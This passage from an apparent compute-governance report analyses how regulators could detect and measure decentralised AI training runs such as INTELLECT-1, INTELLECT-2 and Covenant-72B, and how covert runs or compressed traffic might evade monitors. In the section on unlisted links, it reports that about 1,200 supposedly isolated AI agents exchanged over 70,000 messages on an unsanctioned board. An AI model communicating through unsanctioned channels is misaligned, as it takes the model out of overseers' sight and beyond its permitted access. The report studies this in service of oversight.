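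Of these signs, heavy processor use would apply most directly to covert training. It wouldn't reveal what the work was for, and an owner who found an unfamiliar program would probably just delete it. Traffic patterns are less dependable. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) finds that network detectors have good reported results but work only for the mining protocol they were trained on, and miners can change protocols fairly easily. A detector built around one training method might likewise miss another.

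A covert run would also need many devices, and each has an owner who might notice. If it used 280,000 devices, the number of GPUs Folding@home had, and one owner in a thousand reported a problem, security firms would receive 280 reports. These firms have practice matching such reports, which is a form of linking. They could help a compute monitor, although monitoring proposals concentrate on chip makers, cloud providers and inspectors.

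This depends on somebody watching the device. Sherri Davidoff, LMG's chief executive, said in a webinar quoted by Scientific American that many internet-connected devices are unmonitored and easy to break into. *Performance analysis of common browser extensions for cryptojacking detection* rates the defences available to ordinary users as relatively insufficient. The devices whose owners are least likely to notice are often cameras and household gadgets, which would add little memory or computing power to a training run.

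### Links that nobody listed

Many monitoring proposals assume that an inspector can identify the connections through which machines work together. Parasitic computing is an early counterexample, in which a web server's error message carried the answer to a sum. AI systems have since found such channels for themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

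A monitor that checks only the links designed for computing will therefore miss some exchanges. How much this matters depends on how much data has to be sent. At one kilobyte per message, sending the 20-gigabyte gradient of a 10-billion-parameter model once would take 20 million messages. A service built for short notifications would probably fail, or its operator would notice, long before then. But instructions, scores and short pieces of generated text are small enough to send through almost any channel.

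Measuring the total data leaving a machine makes more sense for a monitor than keeping a list of approved links, because full gradients add gigabytes to that total whichever service carries them. The measurement won't reveal machines that coordinate through small messages, and it works only where somebody can meter the connection. On a home network, that is usually the internet provider.

### Memory as a limit

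Most home devices can't hold a large model at all. A common rule of thumb for training is 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that guide the updates. A 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs:

70×10^9 × 16 bytes ≈ 1.1×10^12 bytes, or 1.1 terabytes

That excludes the intermediate results of each forward pass, which the machine must keep until the backward pass. A phone or home computer might have a few gigabytes free. With 8 gigabytes, it could train a model of about 500 million parameters, and 140 such devices together would have just enough memory to hold one copy of the larger model. Generating text with the finished model takes less memory, but still 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

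A large network would have plenty of memory in total. If each of Folding@home's 280,000 GPUs had 8 gigabytes, together they could hold about 2,000 copies of the 70-billion-parameter model. But the memory is in small pieces, separated by slow connections. DiLoCo doesn't solve this problem, because every replica must still hold the whole model.

### Splitting one model across small devices

Pipeline parallelism gives each device only a few of the model's layers, so no device has to hold the whole model in memory. SWARM, a method that Max Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, applies it to devices on slow networks. The devices still have to exchange data in every training step, which ought to make training over the internet impractical.

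Computing on other people's devices becomes more practical as models get wider. A model's width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token as it passes from layer to layer. Doubling the width doubles how many numbers a device has to send for each token. But a layer has a weight for each pairing of an incoming number with an outgoing one, so doubling the width quadruples both the weights and the computation. Epoch AI calls this difference in growth the square-cube law in its account of SWARM.

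In a common design, a layer of width h has about 12h² weights. Training it takes six operations per weight for each token, or 72h² operations per token. For each token, the device must also upload h numbers in each direction, or 4h bytes at two bytes per number. Each uploaded byte corresponds to 18h operations, so a wider model can do more computation over the same connection. The table applies this ratio to a device that holds one layer and uploads at 60 megabits per second, Epoch AI's figure for a typical home connection.

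| Width of the model | Weights in the layer | Memory to train it | Upload per token | Fastest computation the connection allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.2 billion | 3.2 GB | 16 KB | 0.55×10^12 FLOP/s |
| 8,192 | 0.8 billion | 13 GB | 33 KB | 1.1×10^12 FLOP/s |
| 16,384 | 3.2 billion | 52 GB | 66 KB | 2.2×10^12 FLOP/s |

Zimmerman and colleagues assumed that even an old GPU performs 1.67×10^12 operations per second, before conversion. At the two smaller widths, such a chip would spend part of its time waiting for the connection. At the largest width, the connection could keep up, but the layer would no longer fit on a home device. The squared growth that helps with traffic also increases the memory needed, and dividing a layer among several devices would bring back some of the traffic.

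Pluralis Research, another company working on decentralised training, reduces the amount of data sent between devices. Its Protocol Models restrict the lists being sent to a limited set of patterns, so a much shorter list can describe each one. According to Epoch AI, this makes the lists up to 100 times smaller. With a 100-fold reduction, the upload at a width of 4,096 would fall from 16 kilobytes per token to about 160 bytes, and a device working at the speed in the table would need 0.6 megabits per second instead of 60.

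Cutting the traffic a hundredfold weakens the suggestion that pipeline training would be easier to monitor because it sends so much data. The traffic is still regular, though, because each device must keep exchanging data with its neighbours while it works.

The models trained this way are still small. Pluralis has trained one with 8 billion parameters on a decentralised network and one with 7.5 billion on volunteers' machines, about a ninth of the size of the model in the memory example. The 8-billion-parameter model needs 128 gigabytes by the 16-byte rule, or sixteen devices with 8 gigabytes each. Epoch AI places its training run among the largest decentralised ones, which used between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 operations. That is around the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model and far below its threshold for systemic risk.

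A project that depends on volunteers has to advertise for them, so a monitor could learn about the run from the advertisements and perhaps join it. The monitor's device would hold only a small part of the model, but in a simple pipeline every token passes through every layer. The monitor could therefore measure D, the number of training tokens, for that copy of the model by counting the tokens that reached its device. It would still need to find out the model's full size and how many other copies were training at the same time.

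## INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2: training across continents with rare synchronisation

Devices that each hold a few layers of a model have to exchange data at every step. If each node has enough memory for a full copy, the nodes can work alone for much longer. Epoch AI's estimate that a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years to train over home connections explains why they need to. It assumes ordinary data parallelism. DeepSeek-V3's developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, and each replica has to send its own gradient and receive the combined one, at 32 bits per number:

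Updates: 14.8×10^12 ÷ 63×10^6 ≈ 235,000

Data per update: 2 × 671×10^9 × 32 bits ≈ 4.3×10^13 bits

Time per update: 4.3×10^13 bits ÷ 60×10^6 bits per second ≈ 8 days

Whole run: 235,000 × 8 days ≈ 1.9 million days, or just over 5,000 years

By the same arithmetic, a model that had to synchronise within ten minutes could have only about 600 million parameters.

A developer who can't get a faster connection can synchronise less often and send fewer bits per number. Synchronising once every 500 updates would cut the 5,000 years to 10, and sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 would cut that to about 15 months. Together they would reduce the traffic between the fragments by a factor of 4,000 without reducing the training computation.

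### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, reduces the number of exchanges. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning, a family of methods for training one model on data that stays in many places. Each round has five steps:

1. Every replica copies the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own portion of the training text, without contacting the others. Replica i finishes with weights θᵢ.
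3. Each replica calculates how far it has moved, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. This difference is called the pseudo-gradient because it has one entry per weight, like a gradient, but sums up H steps instead of one.
4. The k replicas average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) ÷ k.
5. An outer update uses Δ to change the shared weights, and the next round begins.

Suppose one weight starts a round at 0.50, and two replicas finish with it at 0.44 and 0.48. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04. The simplest outer update subtracts that average and gives 0.46, halfway between the two replicas' values. Douillard and colleagues found that this performed poorly and used Nesterov momentum instead, which also uses the direction the weights moved in earlier rounds.

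With simple updates and H set to 1, DiLoCo is the same as ordinary data parallelism. With a single round, it amounts to training several models separately and merging them at the end. Developers can choose any value of H in between, so there is no natural point at which several training runs become one.

In Douillard and colleagues' main experiment, eight replicas of a model with 150 million parameters trained for 128 rounds of 500 inner steps. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 15.02 with DiLoCo and 15.30 for a model that used the same computation and data but synchronised at every step. Someone watching the links between the replicas would have had 128 exchanges to detect instead of 64,000.

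When the researchers raised H from 50 to 1,000, the replicas communicated a twentieth as often and perplexity rose by only 2.9%. However, their largest model had just 400 million parameters, and later work found that efficiency falls as the number of replicas grows.

### Smaller and more even exchanges

The other way to reduce traffic is quantisation, or storing each number with fewer bits. Prime Intellect, the start-up behind SYNTHETIC-2, used 8 bits per number in its INTELLECT-1 run. For each block of numbers in the pseudo-gradient, the software measured the average and the spread, divided the likely range into 256 equal intervals, and sent only the interval each number fell into. The receiving node converted the intervals back to numbers before adding them up, to keep rounding errors from building up. Prime Intellect's engineers argue that quantising changes in the weights is safer than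 quantising the weights themselves. Covenant-72B, a later and larger run, compressed its exchanges much further.

The original DiLoCo still needs a fast connection for a short time at each synchronisation, because every replica sends its whole pseudo-gradient at once and then waits. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) reduces this need in three ways. First, the replicas synchronise one group of layers at a time. With two groups, each synchronising every 100 steps (H = 100), the first might synchronise at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. Second, the replicas keep training while data is in transit, and blend the shared result into their own weights a few steps later. Third, they send each number in 4 bits.

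Together these changes cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism. In the researchers' simulations, training runs for models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters spent 95% of their time computing when connections ran at 1 to 5 gigabits per second. Data parallelism needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second to do the same. These figures leave out delays inside each data centre. The researchers also trained real models to check that quality held up, but those had at most 4 billion parameters and only two replicas.

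A later test suggests that the three changes depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reimplemented only the overlap between training and sending, on models with 1.5 billion parameters. At low bandwidth the overlap saved almost no time, and training broke down within about 900 steps. This was probably because the replicas merged the whole model at once from outdated results, which Streaming DiLoCo avoids by handling a few layers at a time.

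Streaming DiLoCo would make monitoring harder if it became widely used. In one of its examples, a model with 100 billion parameters and 108 layers is synchronised three layers at a time, so a hundred inner steps would produce 36 small transfers instead of one large one. A detector that looked for long quiet periods followed by a burst could miss these transfers. A detector that added up the data passing between two sites over a day would be affected only by the quantisation, which reduces the amount of data sent.

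### INTELLECT-1

In late 2024 Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula this took 6×10^22 operations, below the EU's threshold of 10^23 for a general-purpose model. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30 companies and individuals contributed nodes in five countries across North America, Europe and Asia. The run lasted 42 days, starting with 4 nodes and growing to as many as 14 at once, or 112 H100s.

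Each node took 100 inner steps, which lasted about 38 minutes, and then synchronised with the others. Exchanging 8-bit numbers once every 100 steps cut the traffic by a factor of 400 compared with 32-bit exchanges at every step. The time lost to synchronisation depended on how far apart the nodes were.

| Location of the nodes | Median synchronisation time | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
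| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

Epoch AI summarises INTELLECT-1's schedule as 38 minutes of computation followed by 7 minutes of synchronisation. Synchronisation times varied, and some global exchanges took up to twice the median. The connections between nodes ran at 500 megabits to 4 gigabits per second, at least eight times Epoch AI's figure for a typical home upload speed. INTELLECT-1 therefore demonstrated training across scattered data centres, and a network of home computers would have been much slower.

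The changing number of nodes would have made the run difficult to measure from outside. Suppose a monitor knew only that it lasted 42 days and used up to 112 H100s. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and INTELLECT-1's nodes achieved about 36% of their peak rate when training globally. The monitor would calculate:

112 chips × 3.6×10^6 seconds × 10^15 × 0.36 ≈ 1.5×10^23 FLOP

That is about two and a half times the true figure, and it puts the run above the European threshold when it was actually below. Most of the error comes from assuming that all 14 nodes worked throughout. The nodes joined over several weeks, and each time a new one downloaded the current weights, the others stopped for 30 to 60 minutes. When 4 of 12 nodes failed at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy. Meters on the chips would have recorded the computation lost in that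 restart, but 6ND leaves it out. To get the total right, a monitor would need a log of when each node joined, left and worked.

INTELLECT-1 performed reasonably for its size but was not impressive for its date. The base model scored 37.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-7B, a smaller model from 2023 trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1%, and LLaMA-13B scored 46.9%. INTELLECT-1 did worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Further training raised its MMLU score to 49.9%. Epoch AI puts its overall ability close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model from about the same time, trained with a similar amount of computation.

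It is hard to tell how much of this was due to DiLoCo, because the comparison models used different training data and nobody trained the same model in a single data centre. Jaghouar and colleagues treat the results as strong evidence that the method works at 10 billion parameters. Training did stay stable at that scale, but the benchmark scores can't rule out a moderate loss of quality.

### What an observer would have seen

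INTELLECT-1 was easy to find because Prime Intellect publicised it. A public dashboard showed the training in real time, and the technical report thanks the contributors by name. It is more useful for a monitor to ask what the traffic would have revealed without this publicity.

The nodes communicated through a virtual private network, which encrypted everything they sent, so an internet provider could not have read the pseudo-gradients and would have had only the pattern of the traffic to go on. During each synchronisation the nodes formed a ring, and each passed data to the next. Every part of the pseudo-gradient goes round such a ring almost twice, once while the nodes add up their contributions and once while they distribute the result. With 14 nodes and one byte per weight, each node would have sent:

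2 × 13/14 × 10 gigabytes ≈ 19 gigabytes

At the median speed of the global runs, this would appear as about 320 megabits per second for nearly eight minutes, followed by 38 much quieter minutes. During the quiet periods, each node still sent a short signal every two seconds to show that it was working, and a background program kept testing connection speeds. Averaged over the whole cycle, the exchanges come to about 54 megabits per second, which would not stand out at a data centre.

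The timing is more distinctive. The run had reached step 74,700 when it was about 80% complete, which implies a total of about 93,000 steps and 930 synchronisations. A single 19-gigabyte transfer could be a backup, but hundreds of transfers of similar size that start simultaneously at a dozen sites and recur every 45 minutes are much harder to explain as anything but joint work.

However, somebody would have to compare records from several sites to notice the coincidence. Each node sent its data to only one neighbour at a time, so a provider at one site would have seen only a small part of the ring. An investigator who had identified one node could have followed the addresses from site to site, but would have needed help from providers in as many as five countries. The private network's operator might have been a quicker source, since it would normally know which machines were on the network.

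Traffic alone would also have given a rough idea of the model's size. An observer who knew that the nodes sent one byte per weight could infer 10 billion parameters from the 19 gigabytes transferred. An observer who assumed half a byte, as in Streaming DiLoCo, would infer 20 billion. Neither could tell how many tokens the model was trained on, because the size of a pseudo-gradient doesn't depend on how much text the replica has processed.

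### INTELLECT-2

For its next model, INTELLECT-2, released in May 2025, Prime Intellect distributed a different part of the work. It started with QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained. Prime Intellect trained it further by reinforcement learning on 285,000 mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run split across three groups of machines. Generating nodes produced reasoning traces, which are attempts at the problems with the reasoning written out. Validators checked that the traces were genuine. A training cluster that Prime Intellect trusted used the accepted traces to update the weights, then sent the new weights to the generating nodes through relay servers. Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, invited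 anyone to contribute a generating node without approval. Epoch AI reports that over 800 nodes took part.

In each round the training cluster used 4,096 traces, 16 attempts at each of 256 problems. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if its answer was correct and 0 if not, with a small adjustment for length. The update made the model more likely to reason as it had in the attempts that scored better than others at the same problem.

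The slow connections hardly delayed this process. The 62 gigabytes of new weights took 14 minutes on average to reach the nodes, while the training cluster needed 21 or 22 minutes for its part of a round. No machine had to wait for the transfer, because the generating nodes kept working with weights that were at least two rounds old. Jaghouar and colleagues had first tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found no loss of performance with weights up to four rounds old.

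Most of the computation went into generating traces. The generating nodes did 4.5 times as much computation as the training cluster according to one passage of the technical report, and about 4 times as much according to another. Filtering was one reason. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, none is better than the rest and the model learns nothing from them, so the software discarded them and the nodes generated more. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 attempts will succeed about 44% of the time (0.95^16). Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation to take an even larger share of computation as developers train on harder problems, where success is rare.

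### Did INTELLECT-2 improve on its base model?

Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) claims that the training improved QwQ-32B's performance in mathematics and programming. The technical report contains these scores:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
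| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The gains are very small. Each year's AIME contest has 30 problems, so the largest improvement in the table is worth less than one extra problem. Prime Intellect says it was difficult to improve the model much in general because QwQ-32B had already had extensive reinforcement learning.

Others doubt that there was any improvement. Kryś and colleagues cite *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) for benchmark results in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than QwQ-32B. They add that it is unclear whether decentralised training harmed the model or the fault lies in methods that developers also use for reinforcement learning inside a single data centre. The test with 1.5 billion parameters is some evidence that decentralised training did not cause harm through outdated weights, but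 only a second run at a single site with the same recipe could settle the question.

INTELLECT-2 is therefore weak evidence that distributed reinforcement learning can make a strong model stronger, but better evidence that hundreds of independently owned machines can do most of the computation in such a run. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect carried out the reinforcement learning for its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

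### Reasoning traces as fragments

A node that generates text looks much like a machine that answers customers, so a monitor would probably classify it as running a model rather than training one. Its work is part of a training run only because another machine, which may belong to somebody else, later trains on the text.

A monitor that found the whole training cluster but none of the generating nodes would have counted only about a fifth of the computation in INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning. Treating every machine that runs a model as a possible fragment would avoid this undercount, but it would also include the much larger number of machines that serve ordinary customers.

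The European rule on private synthetic data would probably cover the traces, including discarded ones. California's SB 53 lists reinforcement learning, but it is unclear whether that means only the weight updates or also the attempts that lead to them. At INTELLECT-2's ratio, including the attempts makes the compute figure for this stage about five times as high.

A generating node's incoming traffic offers a clue that training is under way. Nodes had to download 62 gigabytes for each new version of the weights, and the training cluster produced one roughly every 20 to 30 minutes. A company that serves customers can load a model once and keep it for weeks, so repeated downloads of a complete model suggest that somebody is still training it. The nodes sent far less data than they received. If the 4,096 traces used in a round averaged 10,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token, they would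 total about 160 megabytes for the whole network, or about a fifth of a megabyte for each of 800 nodes, not counting discarded traces and technical data. A limit on outgoing data would therefore not have revealed these machines.

INTELLECT-2's nodes would also have been easier to link than those of INTELLECT-1, because they all downloaded the weights from the same relay servers. A monitor that located one relay could have listed the addresses that connected to it, whereas in INTELLECT-1 it would have had to follow the ring from one site to the next.

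Prime Intellect's own records provided even better evidence. The company did not know or necessarily trust the contributors, so it had to check their work, and these checks are a form of attribution. A discovery service stored each node's hardware details and internet address, and a shared ledger recorded its contributions. The node also had to submit a proof for every trace, using a method called TOPLOC. While the model generates text, TOPLOC records a compact fingerprint of its internal calculations every 32 tokens. A validator with the same weights runs the finished text through the model, which can be up to a hundred times faster than generating it, and compares the fingerprints. A node that used a different model, or a version of the right one that needs less compute, would fail the check and be removed from the network.

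With access to those proofs and the saved weights, a regulator could establish that a trace came from a particular version of INTELLECT-2, and could add up the accepted work node by node. The proofs slowed generation by only about 1%, so keeping them is a small burden for a developer. Such checks depend on an organisation that holds the records and is willing to share them. Prime Intellect centrally ran the discovery service and the software that assigned the work, but Jaghouar and colleagues describe this as a limitation and plan to replace both with a peer-to-peer system with no central coordinator.

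## Covenant-72B: a model trained by peers who need not be known

Prime Intellect chose who could take part in INTELLECT-1. For INTELLECT-2, it let strangers generate text but kept the weight updates on a cluster it trusted. Covenant AI, another company working on decentralised training, gave up that control for Covenant-72B, a language model with 72.7 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that anyone with suitable hardware could join the run over the internet and contribute updates to the weights without asking for approval.

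The model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × 72.7×10^9 × 1.1×10^12 ≈ 4.8×10^23 FLOP

That is eight times the computation of INTELLECT-1 and nearly five times the European threshold for a general-purpose model, but about a twentieth of the threshold for systemic risk.

### Participants, hardware and results

Each participant, which Lidin and colleagues call a peer, ran a full replica of the model and was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, a newer chip than the H100. By the 16-byte rule, a replica needs about 1.2 terabytes of memory, so home computers could not take part. In each round, the software combined updates from at most 20 peers. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates and 16.9 had theirs accepted. At least 70 different peers contributed over the whole run.

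The paper gives no start or end date, but it reports 6,190 rounds, each with 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication. If the rounds ran without a break, the run took about 91 days. At one stage too few peers were taking part, and the team lengthened the training schedule to reach its target number of tokens.

Covenant-72B did about as well as LLM360's K2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, two models of similar size trained in conventional clusters. The compute figures below come from the 6ND formula, and the scores are percentages.

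| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8×10^23 | 5.5×10^23 | 8.4×10^23 | 6×10^22 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous words) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |

Covenant-72B took the lead on MMLU only in its last 90 rounds of training. Before then it scored 62.5, below both K2 and LLaMA-2-70B. In those rounds it trained on 14.2 billion tokens of better data, about a quarter of them instruction examples, and its score rose by 4.6 points. The choice of data can therefore matter more to this comparison than where the training took place. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so a model that matches it in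 2026 is far behind the frontier.

Lidin and colleagues describe the run as the largest of its kind. A rival company, 0G Labs (2026), disputes this in a press release, claiming that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over ordinary connections in July 2025, though a larger model does not necessarily mean a larger training run. 0G Labs has promised to publish the weights and training records of a second version, which would make its claims easier to check.

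### How SparseLoCo shrinks each update

DiLoCo makes synchronisation rarer, but each replica still sends one number for every weight. Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, a method from Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, which sends only the largest numbers. After 30 inner steps, each peer did the following:

1. It calculated its pseudo-gradient and added 95% of the remainder it had kept from earlier rounds.
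2. It divided the result into blocks of 4,096 numbers and picked the 64 largest in each block, ignoring plus and minus signs.
3. It rounded each chosen number to one of four values, which takes 2 bits, and attached the number's position in the block, which takes 12 bits.
4. It subtracted what it was about to send from the full result and kept the difference as the new remainder.

Every peer then averaged the accepted updates and applied the average to its own copy, so that all copies stayed identical.

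Keeping the remainder is called error feedback, and it means that small but persistent changes can eventually be sent. Suppose a peer's training moves one weight by 0.010 in the same direction every round, which is too little to be among the 64 largest changes. The stored amount grows to 0.0195 after two rounds and about 0.0285 after three. Once it is large enough to be among the 64 largest, the peer sends it and the remainder for that weight drops to nearly zero.

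Sarfi and colleagues tested the method on a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas. Loss, a measure of prediction error, was 2.69 with ordinary training, 2.76 with DiLoCo and 2.70 with SparseLoCo, although SparseLoCo's updates were a thirtieth the size of DiLoCo's. Sending randomly chosen numbers instead of the largest raised the loss to 2.98. The researchers think the remainder serves the same purpose as DiLoCo's momentum, because it also carries information from earlier rounds.

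More replicas still reduce quality. With 50 inner steps, the best loss SparseLoCo achieved rose from 2.78 with eight replicas to 2.88 with 32, while ordinary training stayed at 2.69. This gives reason to doubt that a run could grow indefinitely by admitting more peers.

For Covenant-72B, the data one peer sent at each synchronisation comes to:

Numbers sent: 72.7×10^9 × 64 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 1.14×10^9

Data sent: 1.14×10^9 × 14 bits ≈ 1.6×10^10 bits, or 2 gigabytes

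A full update at 32 bits per number would take 291 gigabytes, about 146 times the size of the compressed update, which agrees with the compression that Lidin and colleagues report. At 8 bits per number, which INTELLECT-1 already used, a full update would be about 37 times the compressed size. Each Covenant-72B update was about a fifth of the size of an INTELLECT-1 update, although the model is seven times as large.

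### Updates exchanged through cloud storage

Each peer uploaded its update to its own storage space at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and the others downloaded it from there, so the peers did not connect to one another directly. In a round with 20 accepted updates, a peer uploaded 2 gigabytes and downloaded about 38, which averages to about 13 megabits per second out and 240 in. A monitor looking for training in outgoing traffic would probably overlook such a machine, but the incoming traffic is heavy and recurs every 21 minutes.

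Lidin and colleagues report that the peers spent 94.5% of the time computing, or 20 minutes out of 21 minutes and 10 seconds. The other 70 seconds, spent on communication, seem to come from a test that Sarfi and colleagues describe, with a 70-billion-parameter model and a connection that never exceeded 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. But at those speeds, uploading 2 gigabytes takes 145 seconds and downloading 38 gigabytes takes about ten minutes, far longer than the reported 70 seconds. Speeds of 110 and 500 megabytes per second would come much closer, but neither paper gives them. Until somebody explains the difference, the 94.5% rests only on the team's own report.

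Even an accurate count of chip-hours doesn't measure how hard the chips worked. In one round each peer processed 11.8 million tokens, which took about 5.1×10^18 FLOP. Over 20 minutes, that is 5.4×10^14 operations per second for each of its eight chips. In a simulation of similar training, Sarfi and colleagues assumed 1.8×10^15. A monitor that multiplied chip-hours by that rate would overestimate the run's compute more than threefold, and one that assumed half the rate would still be about 70% too high. The chips' rate may have been low partly because the rounds had a fixed length, so a peer that finished its 30 steps early had to wait for the rest.

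### How strangers check and pay each other

An open run attracts people who want the pay without doing the work. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in its own cryptocurrency for AI tasks and records the payments on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers. A program called Gauntlet determined which updates to accept and how much each peer earned. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced Gauntlet in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* and used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

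Gauntlet relies on validators, participants who judge the others' work. A validator takes a small batch of text and measures the model's loss L before and after applying a scaled-down version of one peer's update Δ to the weights θ:

Score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.496, the peer scores 0.004. An update that raises the loss gets a negative score. These scores vary greatly from round to round, and the validator can test only a few peers each time. Gauntlet therefore uses the scores to rank the peers tested together and builds up a rating for each peer over many rounds, much as chess rating systems do.

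A peer could still copy somebody else's update, so Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of the training text. The validator tests the update on that portion and on other text. The update should improve the model more on the assigned portion only if the peer actually trained on it. Quicker checks test whether the update arrived on time, in the right format and from an up-to-date copy of the model. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, each failed check cut part of the peer's score by a quarter.

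Each peer's pay in that run was proportional to the square of its lead over the lowest-scoring peer. Peers leading by 3, 2 and 1 points would be paid in the ratio 9:4:1. The aim was to make one strong peer with ten GPUs more profitable than ten weak peers with one each.

Bittensor projects have tried other reward rules. An earlier project gave the whole reward to the winner, which encouraged participants to hoard their models. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes its replacement, which divides one model among many machines and pays each machine in proportion to its work.

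Another approach is to require a deposit. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes schemes in which validators recalculate an occasional update and destroy the deposit of anyone who cheated. If they check one update in a hundred and cheating saves a dollar of computing, the penalty must exceed $100 to make cheating unprofitable. The validators must also tolerate small differences, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different machines.

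Gauntlet is designed not to recalculate anything, because peers are allowed to improve on the standard method. It pays peers according to how much their updates help and does not directly measure the operations behind them. This suits the organisers better than it would suit a monitor. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, peers could earn more by processing extra text. Lidin and colleagues could only estimate the total afterwards, at between 100 and 200 billion tokens, so even the people who ran the project knew its training compute only to within a factor of two.

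### What the records would give a monitor

Linking the fragments of Covenant-72B's training would have been almost trivial. The blockchain listed the project's registered peers, their scores, and the keys that let anyone read their storage, which held the updates. A monitor could have downloaded the updates and repeated the validator's test to confirm that a peer was training and that its update belonged to this model.

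Adding up the computation is harder, but the records allow a fair estimate. Each contributing peer was supposed to process 192 passages of 2,048 tokens in each of the 30 steps in a round. With an average of 16.9 peers per round over 6,190 rounds, the total is 1.23 trillion tokens, about 12% more than the team reports. The difference does not move the run across a European threshold.

Some of the peers' work was rejected. If the 24.4 active peers all did equal amounts of work, their machines did about 44% more computation than went into the accepted updates. 6ND leaves out this extra computation, as it does the restart in INTELLECT-1. Meters on the peers' chips would include it but might miss the last stage, because Covenant AI fine-tuned the model outside the open network, on 14.8 billion tokens. That added only about 1.3% to the total, but the gap would be larger for a developer that did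 more of its training after the public run.

Much of this evidence may not last. The blockchain keeps scores and keys, but peers can delete their updates from storage, so a monitor would have to save them during the run. The accepted updates total roughly 210 terabytes.

The records contain far less information about who the peers were. Lidin and colleagues emphasise that their earlier run required no approval or identification. The figure of 70 peers for Covenant-72B is a count of identification numbers on the blockchain. Because these can change hands, the Covenant-72B team treats 70 as a minimum. But the true number of participants could be lower if one owner registered several peers with separate hardware. Cloudflare would normally have account details for the storage, and whoever rented out the chips would know their customers, but a monitor would need their cooperation to find out who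 was using a given identification number.

These records exist because the peers had no reason to trust one another. Participants who trusted one another would have less need to publish their scores and updates, so the pieces of a private run may not be as easy to link as the pieces of this one.

### Who is the developer, and what can be ordered to stop?

Anyone could join the run, but Covenant AI's team directed it. The team chose the model's design, prepared the data, changed the training settings when progress slowed, fine-tuned the model and published the weights. Under the European guidelines, a consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, and Covenant AI would be the obvious candidate for that role. The provider would be harder to identify if the peers had voted on such decisions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, lists two unsolved questions: who should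 take part in governing a model, and how a blockchain could enforce their decisions on training.

Ansari warns that peer-to-peer training leaves a regulator with no single point of control. Covenant-72B had several, with different effects.

| Who receives the order | What they control | Likely effect during training |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant AI | Data, settings, software | Ends the official run |
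| Leading validator | Scores, choice of updates | Halts progress until another takes over |
| Cloudflare | Exchange of updates | Halts progress until the organisers find other storage |
| Bittensor | Registration, pay | Removes the reason to take part |
| One peer | Its own chips | Almost none, as a spare peer steps in |

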